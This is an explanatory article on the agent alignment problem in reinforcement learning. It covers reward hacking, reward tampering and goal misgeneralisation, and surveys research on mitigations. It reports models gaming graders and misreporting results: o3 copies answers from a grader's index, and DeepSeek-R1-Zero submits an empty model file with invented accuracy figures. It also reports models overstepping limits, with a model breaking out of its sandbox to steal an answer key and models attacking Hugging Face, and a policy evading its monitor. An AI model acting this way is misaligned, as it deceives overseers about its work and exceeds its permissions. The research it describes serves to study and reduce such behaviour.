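# The agent alignment problem in reinforcement learning: why trained agents depart from what their users want, and what feedback can do about it

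## What is the agent alignment problem?

The agent alignment problem is how to create an agent that behaves as its user intends. An agent is a program that repeatedly acts in an environment and observes the results, such as software that plays a video game, a robot's controller, or a language model that operates a web browser. The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success called the reward. Users rarely have such a signal, so someone has to translate what they want, which is often vague, into numbers.

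### How a reinforcement learning agent works

A household robot carrying dirty cups from the living room to the dishwasher is always in some *state*, which includes where it is, where the cups are, and whether anyone is in the way. It then takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper. The resulting move to a new state is a *transition*. Transitions can involve chance, since a wet cup sometimes slips. The robot chooses each action using a *policy*, a rule it learned in training. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Ebrahimi, 2024) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. Its example of a stochastic policy is a chess program that picks among three moves with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the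 robot's trip from the sofa to the dishwasher.

The *reward function* gives a number to each step. Suppose the robot's designer chooses 1 for every cup that lands in the dishwasher and 0 for everything else. Training pushes the robot towards policies that collect a high total, and that total is the *return*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time *t* as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

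where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also makes early rewards count for more, so the agent hurries. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86, to the return; after 17 steps it adds 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

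Choosing the discount factor already requires a judgement about what the user wants. Murphy calculates that for an agent acting ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. If our robot needs fifteen seconds to deliver a cup, that setting shrinks the reward for delivery to less than a thousandth of its undiscounted value.

Because chance enters, one policy can produce many trajectories, and the usual objective is therefore the *expected* return, an average over all of them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, defines the aim of reinforcement learning this way. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is

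$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

that is, the probability of the starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the surroundings respond with the next state. Training changes only $\pi$. The user appears nowhere in the formula, and can influence the result only through the reward.

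Now suppose that the direct route to the dishwasher takes 15 steps and passes close to a child on the carpet, while a detour takes 17. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route has a return of 0.86 and the detour 0.84, so a well-trained robot takes the direct route past the child. The robot has learned exactly what it was rewarded for. The designer never specified that it should keep its distance from the child, which any parent would take for granted.

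### What counts as a solution

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses much the same setup but deliberately leaves out the reward function. The agent acts, receives observations (such as a camera image, which may show only part of the state), and chooses its next action based on its whole history so far. Instead of a reward function, the environment includes a channel through which the user communicates intentions to the agent. The paper leaves the form of this channel open, so the user might demonstrate the task, score the agent's attempts, compare two of them or write out an objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the user supplies a finished reward function. A solution to the agent alignment problem is "a policy producing behavior that is ...".

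The environment alone therefore does not determine the solution. Two flats might have identical furniture, robots and cups, but one tenant wants every cup cleared immediately, while the other drinks a cup of tea over three hours and wants it left alone. The states, actions and transitions are identical, but the right policies differ, and the robot cannot learn which tenant it is working for just by practising in the living room.

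Leike and colleagues credit the first formal treatment of the problem to Dewey (2011). In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argued that maximising reward does not match human goals and proposed agents that learn an initially unknown utility function from evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem as a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is. They compare this to an employer designing incentives for an employee, but see a large difference in that employees have desires of their own, whereas the robot's misalignment comes entirely from what it has not been told. Leike and colleagues' definition is broader because it applies to the agent's policy, so an agent that had the correct reward function but learned badly from it would still fall short.

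The definition covers only one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of several people, and when an agent ought to disobey. In the slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) called these questions important but again set them aside. In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues maintain that their approach works with any ethical outlook, given enough feedback, though they grant that the outlook might affect how much is enough. Setting these questions aside is a reasonable way to isolate a technical problem, but it means that a robot that faithfully helps a burglar counts as aligned. It also means that the problem has no defined solution for a household with two tenants until somebody decides whose preferences the robot should follow.

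### Why the intention is usually implicit

Unlike video games, tasks such as ordering food, answering email and running a business do not come with a score. Leike and colleagues point out that the objective for such tasks is available only indirectly, through what the user has in mind. The user could not spell out much of this. The parent in the example would object at once on seeing the robot graze the child, but would probably not have thought to list "keep clear of children" beside "put the cups in the dishwasher".

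People also get their objectives wrong when they try to state them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for cleaning up dirt, earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Learning objectives by watching people can also go wrong, because the robot may adopt a person's objective as its own. A robot could infer from its owner's morning routine that the owner wants coffee, but the owner would like the robot to make coffee, not to start wanting it.

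Leike and colleagues make the same objection to the cooperative game, which assumes that the human observes their own reward function. They argue that a user who could do that could simply specify the function to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, leaving little to solve. The objection seems right, but the game still captures a robot's reason to ask when it is uncertain about its goal, which a fixed reward function leaves out.

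Forbidding surprising behaviour would not help either. In its match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that no human would have recommended, and the move turned the game in its favour. Other agents have found equally unexpected ways to score by exploiting bugs in the simulators they were trained in. People admire the Go move and deplore the exploits because of what they wanted from each system, so an agent can't tell the two apart without some understanding of what people want.

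A suitable reward function exists in principle. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. Leike and colleagues argue that if *H* is not empty, one can define a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history belongs to *H*, and an optimal policy for that reward will behave as intended. Where chance can spoil even good behaviour, the argument also needs a policy that is certain to stay within *H*. Nobody can write out *H*, so the practical questions are whether a learned reward function can represent it, whether a realistic amount of data is enough to learn it, whether the result carries over to new situations, and how close the trained agent then comes to behaving as intended.

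### Learning what to achieve apart from how

Leike and colleagues propose *reward modelling*, which separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. The user gives feedback on behaviour, and a learning algorithm uses it to build a *reward model*, a reward function that nobody wrote by hand. The agent learns its policy from the rewards this model provides. The reward model and the policy are trained at the same time, so the user can respond to what the agent is currently doing.

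Several practical benefits follow. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can take weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. No user could comment on every step, but a reward model can provide feedback on the steps nobody watched. A better learning algorithm can also replace the old one without any change to the objective. Finally, the user does not have to work out which past actions led to a result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If a glass cracks as the dishwasher door closes, the cause may be how the robot stacked the plates forty steps earlier. The user only needs to object to the cracked glass, and the learning algorithm has to work out the cause.

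Because the reward model and the policy are separate, one can check each for faults. If a robot brushes past a child, its reward model may not account for children, or the reward model may penalise the near miss correctly while the policy has failed to learn from the penalty. An observer can't tell which fault is present from the robot's behaviour alone.

Leike and colleagues state two assumptions behind the approach. One is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it has enough labelled examples. They concede that learned models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs crafted to fool them, but consider these weaknesses relevant rather than fatal. The comparison with cats and dogs may understate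 the difficulty, because photographs of cats aren't usually chosen to mislead a classifier, whereas training pushes an agent towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. This is one source of reward hacking.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A user who cannot program a robot hand to grip a wine glass can still see whether the glass arrived whole. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues support it with an example from the theory of computation. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as finding it, though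 they expect judging to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. Leike's later essay *What is the alignment problem?* reserves the name "hard problem of alignment" for tasks that humans find difficult to evaluate, where this assumption may not hold.

### What makes the problem harder

Leike and colleagues list three properties of a task that make alignment harder. The first is complexity, because a more complex task depends on more details of what the user wants. Clearing cups, for example, takes less knowledge of a household than running it. The second is the agent's means of acting. A single robot arm can reach only nearby objects, while an agent with a web browser can reach most of the internet. The third is the number of opportunities for unacceptable outcomes, which are results so bad that the agent should never bring them about. An agent that picks music has few such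 opportunities, fewer than one that cleans a room.

Better performance can both cause and prevent unwanted behaviour. More training, a larger network or a longer planning horizon makes surprising behaviour more likely. The cup robot's reward is 1 for every cup in the dishwasher, and a strong learner is more likely than a weak one to discover that clean cups from the cupboard count too. But the stronger robot is also better at steering round a child, if its reward gives it a reason to. Leike and colleagues conclude that how much misalignment can be tolerated and how much trust is needed both depend on the agent's level of performance.

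Language-model agents now combine most of these difficulties. According to the 2018 paper, essentially any economically valuable task on a computer fits the reinforcement learning framework, and developers have since gone a long way towards treating such tasks that way. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Leike writes that reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of making these models. He lists worrying signs in early models trained with a lot of it, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to hacking test cases. He nevertheless thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable.

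### Repairing an agent that already exists

Much alignment research is about how to give an untrained agent the right objective. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, instead start with an agent that already works and a user who dislikes some of what it does. They too describe the goal as agents that "act as the users envision", but they focus on the difficulty of helping users easily diagnose and repair unacceptable outcomes with as little feedback as possible.

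Diagnosis comes first because the same fault can call for different corrections. Suppose the cup robot always ignores one side table. Its reward may leave that table out, its camera may miss glass against a pale surface, or it may never have explored that corner during training. Telling it again that cups belong in the dishwasher would fix none of these. The limit on feedback matters just as much, since an owner who would happily answer ten questions about cups will not answer ten thousand. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's answer is communication in both directions, with the agent explaining its choice and the user correcting it in the same terms, and they tried it on 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning, using a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*

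Their version of the problem is easier than the general one in two ways. They assume that an expert has already designed an effective reward function, with positive values for desirable states and negative values for undesirable ones, so the user only has to adjust an objective, not create one. They also use "unacceptable" loosely. For Leike and colleagues, a simulation contains no unacceptable outcomes, because in the worst case someone can stop the program and restart it. A game character that keeps running into an enemy is a nuisance, and its owner can watch it happen, work out why and fix it. This approach works for faults that a user can tolerate seeing at least once, such as the neglected side table, but not for an injury to the child.

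## Why does rewarding an agent produce behaviour nobody wanted?

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi start from a correct reward function written by an expert, but experts often make mistakes in reward functions, and a small mistake can have large effects. A learning algorithm compares policies only by the reward they collect, so if an unintended behaviour earns more reward than the intended one, enough training will tend to find it. Getting high reward in a way that the designer or user did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

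### A boat that never finishes

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

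A simplified race shows the arithmetic. Suppose finishing pays 10 once, at step 10, while circling pays 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two returns are

$$\text{finishing: } 10 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 6 \qquad\qquad \text{circling: } 1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.95} = 20$$

The boat circles. To change that, the designer would have to raise the prize above $20/0.95^{10}$, or about 33, which is hard to guess from rewards of 10 and 1. Changing the discount factor alone doesn't help, because a high one makes endless circling worth more and a low one makes a prize ten steps away worth almost nothing. The prize has to exceed $1/(\gamma^{10}(1-\gamma))$, which is at least 28.5 for every value of $\gamma$.

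Designers have a good reason to reward an agent for hitting targets. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that the reward that matches a task exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and hard for agents to learn from. A boat that steers at random may never cross the finishing line, and so never receive a reward. Experts therefore substitute a denser reward, which they usually find by trial and error.

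DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a *shaping reward*, meaning extra reward on the way to the goal, and notes that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". To make it so, the designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as one that rises nearer the finish, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. If the potential is bounded, and zero where the race ends, these rewards cancel over a whole trajectory, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Circling then brings no extra reward. The method works for a race because distance to the finish is easy to measure, but there is no such measure for running a household well.

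The same reasoning applies to any reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the reward that the designer intended, and let $E(\pi)$ be the error, so that the agent actually collects $J(\pi) + E(\pi)$. Training looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the largest sum, while the designer wants $\pi^*$, which has the largest $J$. Since $\hat\pi$ collects at least as much as $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le E(\hat\pi) - E(\pi^*)$$

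An error that is equal for all policies therefore does no harm. But a large positive error on one policy can ruin a reward function that is right about all the others. In the simplified race, if the designer cares only about finishing, the error is 20 for circling and 0 for going straight to the line. The agent circles, and the designer loses the entire 6 that finishing is worth.

### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

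The boat exploited what the scoring system rewarded without altering the system itself, which Leike and colleagues call reward gaming. An agent can also interfere with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this *reward tampering*. Suppose that a camera above the dishwasher counts cups to compute the household robot's reward. Loading clean cups from the cupboard would be reward gaming. Taping a photograph of a full rack over the lens would tamper with the reward function's input, and rewriting the counting program would tamper with the function itself. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists another kind of tampering, in which the agent influences the users whose feedback trains a reward model.

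The survey describes a small grid in which an agent gains reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. The parameters of the reward function are part of the grid, and the agent can change them by visiting a particular tile. The designer intended the original parameters, but an agent that maximises the reward it receives has a reason to visit the tile if the change would reward pushing rocks too.

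Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that remove this incentive. According to the survey, these principles cut causal links so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the reward process. For instance, an agent that scores its plans with its current reward function has no reason to change that function. However, the principles do not correct a bad reward function. The boat would keep circling because its current reward function favours doing so.

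### Learned rewards can fail in the same way

Leike and colleagues' reward modelling looks like a remedy, because a user who didn't foresee the agent circling in the lagoon can still object to it. But this feedback depends on someone seeing the behaviour.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a reward model is no longer updated. They first trained agents on nine Atari games using reward models instead of the game score, collecting feedback as comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so human error was not a factor. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

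Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models in nine games. In none of them did the new agents do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score rose during training while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the learned reward. With continuing feedback, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Reward hacking persisted only when the feedback had stopped, although noisy labels sometimes caused temporary lapses even with live feedback. A learned reward function is therefore most reliable for behaviour like that of the agents it learned from, and training steadily moves the agent away from that behaviour.

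### How hard can one optimise a reward model?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline in language models. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They did this with both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

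They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how fast over-optimisation eats into it, with separate values for each method. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

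Random error in the proxy explains only part of the curve. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, half a point of true score, so the true score never falls. Because the measured true score does fall, Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or another mechanism also contributes.

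Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. To the researchers' surprise, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings. The gold model was itself a neural network, so the exact coefficients may not carry over to human judges.

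Dropping the reward model does not solve the problem. *Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

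Gao and colleagues had no clean law for how the amount of data sets the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread in true quality between answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the improvement over the starting policy is at most about

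$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

The data term has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can be expected to beat the best of those $2pM$. On average, the best of $N$ normally distributed values is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

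This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a reward model by collecting more of the same data. Ignoring $p$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. But the proof assumes that someone chose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. That assumption does not hold for Ibarz and colleagues' annotators, who judged what the agent was doing at the time.

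### Goblins

A learned reward can also favour something that nobody thought to check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions.

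A reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style made creature words such as "goblin" more common in answers from OpenAI's models. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with these words higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy prompt, but use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread partly to a loop in which answers containing goblins were used in later training.

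OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. Mentions of goblins do little harm, and people notice them. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers could make overconfidence spread in the same way without anyone reporting it.

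### Agents that work beside their own tests

Coding agents are often rewarded by a program that tests their code, and the agent may be able to read or even edit the test files. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 language models exploit such setups. The tasks came in four families, such as building a data pipeline or investigating a fault through server logs, each with six steps. The models had a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task. Every task could be solved honestly, and the instructions did not mention cheating. A grader that the agent could not access recomputed the correct answers, and a separate set of rules searched the agent's commands for exploits, so a run could be marked both correct and dishonest.

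In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It used only two calls, by listing the files, finding the grader's index, and copying the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

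Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter limits, but with the same shortcuts available. Exploit rates for seven of the models were:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
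| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training. V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher in all four families. Thaman treats this as strong evidence about training pipelines dominated by reinforcement learning, but not as a clean test of reinforcement learning alone, because the pipelines also differed in other ways. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, but their exploit rate on the standard tasks was zero.

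*Steering RL Training* reports a cleaner experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a flaw in the set-up let the model's own code replace that function, which is a form of tampering. Nobody told the model about the flaw. Before training, it exploited or tried to exploit the flaw 0.09 per cent of the time. It discovered the trick within roughly 80 to 100 training steps, and after training it succeeded on about 79 per cent of problems. Training on the same problems without the flaw left the rate at about zero, so reinforcement learning produced the cheating, but only when cheating was rewarded.

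The habit can also spread beyond the training tasks. In 2026 Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It appeared aligned on tests with no obvious grader to satisfy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. Anthropic's experiment makes reward hacking in training a plausible cause of such incidents, though it cannot establish what caused any particular one.

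### Do more capable models hack more often?

The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which sets tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, found less hacking in more capable models. On software tasks run by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up.

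In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 per cent), but the exploit rate was 0 per cent for Opus and 11.8 per cent for o3. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern after planting exploits in text games such as Wordle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of their games when not hacking (58.3 and 56.9 per cent), but Sonnet hacked in 9.5 per cent of trials and GLM in 25.9 per cent.

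Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks were for each model. Roth and colleagues found that hacking generally increased as they made a game harder, which agrees with Thaman's results. A more capable model finds a given task easier and so has less to gain from a shortcut, but it is also better at finding shortcuts, and people give it harder work. Hacking could therefore fall on a benchmark with fixed tasks while rising in actual use. There is less dispute that the hacks have become more sophisticated. In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

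### What reduces reward hacking

The easiest remedy to try is telling the model not to hack. METR tried this in 2025 on a task where the model hacked in 80 per cent of runs. According to METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, the rate stayed at 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", fell to 70 when it asked the model not to reward hack, and rose to 95 when it asked the model to use only methods that the designer had probably intended.

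In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 hacked in all ten runs of a task to speed up a training script. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced hacking to three runs in ten. Even with so few runs, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, although a single language model judged what counted as hacking. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate in all five models they tested, but not to zero. Instructions can evidently help, but their effect varies too much with the wording, model and task to rely on.

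Making the environment harder to exploit works better. Thaman blocked access to files the agent did not need, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. These measures stop only the exploits someone has anticipated, and Thaman expects diminishing returns unless graders improve along with the models. Rogero gives an example in which the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but their agents tried other commands to get round the block.

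Another option is to penalise hacking during training. In *Steering RL Training*, a monitor flagged hacked answers, and the model lost as much reward for each flag as it would gain for a correct solution. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about zero and the model solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Discarding the flagged answers instead worked slightly less well, leaving hacking at 0.9 per cent. But real monitors make mistakes. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, the model still learned to hack in one of three training runs.

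If the monitor catches nine hacks in ten, the average hack still earns a tenth of the full reward. An honest attempt earns less than that on average if the model solves the problem less than one time in ten. Larger penalties would correct this, but they would discourage good code too when the monitor flags honest work by mistake. Models may also learn to evade the monitor. In one run, the answers grew unusually long, and the monitor, a language model, was worse at judging long answers.

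*Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Developers then remove that prompt, in the hope that the model has learned to hack only when invited to. In *Steering RL Training*, models from some runs hacked little once the prompt was gone, while models from other runs hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. The technique has been more successful at stopping reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage. Rogero notes that it has known gaps even there, and its developers recommend it only in combination with other defences.

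## Why can an agent fail even when its reward is right?

The boat in CoastRunners did what its score rewarded. Correcting the score would remove the reason to circle, but it wouldn't guarantee that the boat would finish the race, because the agent would still have to learn to do so from the corrected score. Leike and colleagues use the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward its behaviour suggests it is pursuing.

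They identify the second gap through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Suppose the designer of the cup robot wrote "1 for every cup", but a perfect version of this method, applied to the robot's behaviour, returned "1 for every cup except those on the side table". The gap would be the exception for cups on the side table. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. A difference between two reward functions therefore matters only if they favour different behaviour.

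### Where the gap comes from

An agent with the right reward can still fail because it explores too little. Leike and colleagues note that even an agent that draws the best possible conclusions from its beliefs may never find the best policy. Suppose the cup robot knows a route that earns 1 per round for ever, and has never tried a second door. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that the door leads to a short cut worth 2 per round, and a 60 per cent chance that it will get stuck there and earn nothing again. Trying the door is worth 0.8 per round on average, so the robot keeps to the old route and never finds the short cut, even if it exists.

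The reward may also be too sparse, as it would be for a boat rewarded only for finishing. If a robot gets a reward only after 20 correct moves in a row, and picks each move at random from four options, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

The scale of the rewards can also make an agent fail. Dividing every reward by a thousand doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what the agent learns, because many learning algorithms add a small bonus for varied actions to keep the agent exploring. If that bonus is worth 0.01 per step and a delivered cup only 0.001, the robot does better by moving at random.

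Training can also stop before the agent has learned the behavior its reward favors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a gridworld in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which regrow faster when more of them are left. The best policy spares trees when they are scarce. As the agent learned to chop, its reward rose to a peak. It then cleared almost every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. Anyone who had stopped training at the peak would have deployed an agent about to destroy its own supply of trees. In versions where trees could not regrow once all of them were gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

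An agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions can fail because its predictions are wrong. A robot carrying cups that expects wet cups to be as easy to grip as dry ones will turn too fast and drop them, even though its reward correctly favours unbroken cups. Better predictions would fix this. However, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that better predictions can make matters worse if the reward model used for planning is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

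Finally, the agent may meet situations that were absent from training, which is known as *distribution shift*. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, then flipped its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map. Leike and colleagues consider distribution shift less severe for a policy than for a reward model, because further training can sometimes restore the policy if the reward model still works.

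### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This differs from a loss of competence, as when an agent gets stuck. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced by *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In each level, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

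Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels until they reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The training reward could not have prevented this. Let $R$ be the true reward, which pays 10 for touching the coin, and let $R'$ pay 10 for reaching the end of the level. On the training levels an agent did both at once or neither, so every policy $\pi$ had the same return under both:

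$$J_R(\pi) = J_{R'}(\pi) \quad \text{on every training level}$$

More training on the same levels would not have changed this. The outcome depended on the *inductive biases* of the network and the learning algorithm, their tendency to learn some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or that give more frequent guidance. Going right helps almost everywhere in CoinRun and doesn't require recognising a coin.

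Success rates can hide the failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that chose at random among moving right, up-right and down-right managed 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In Shah and colleagues' replication, making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced that agent's behaviour.

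Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent collected coins wherever they lay.

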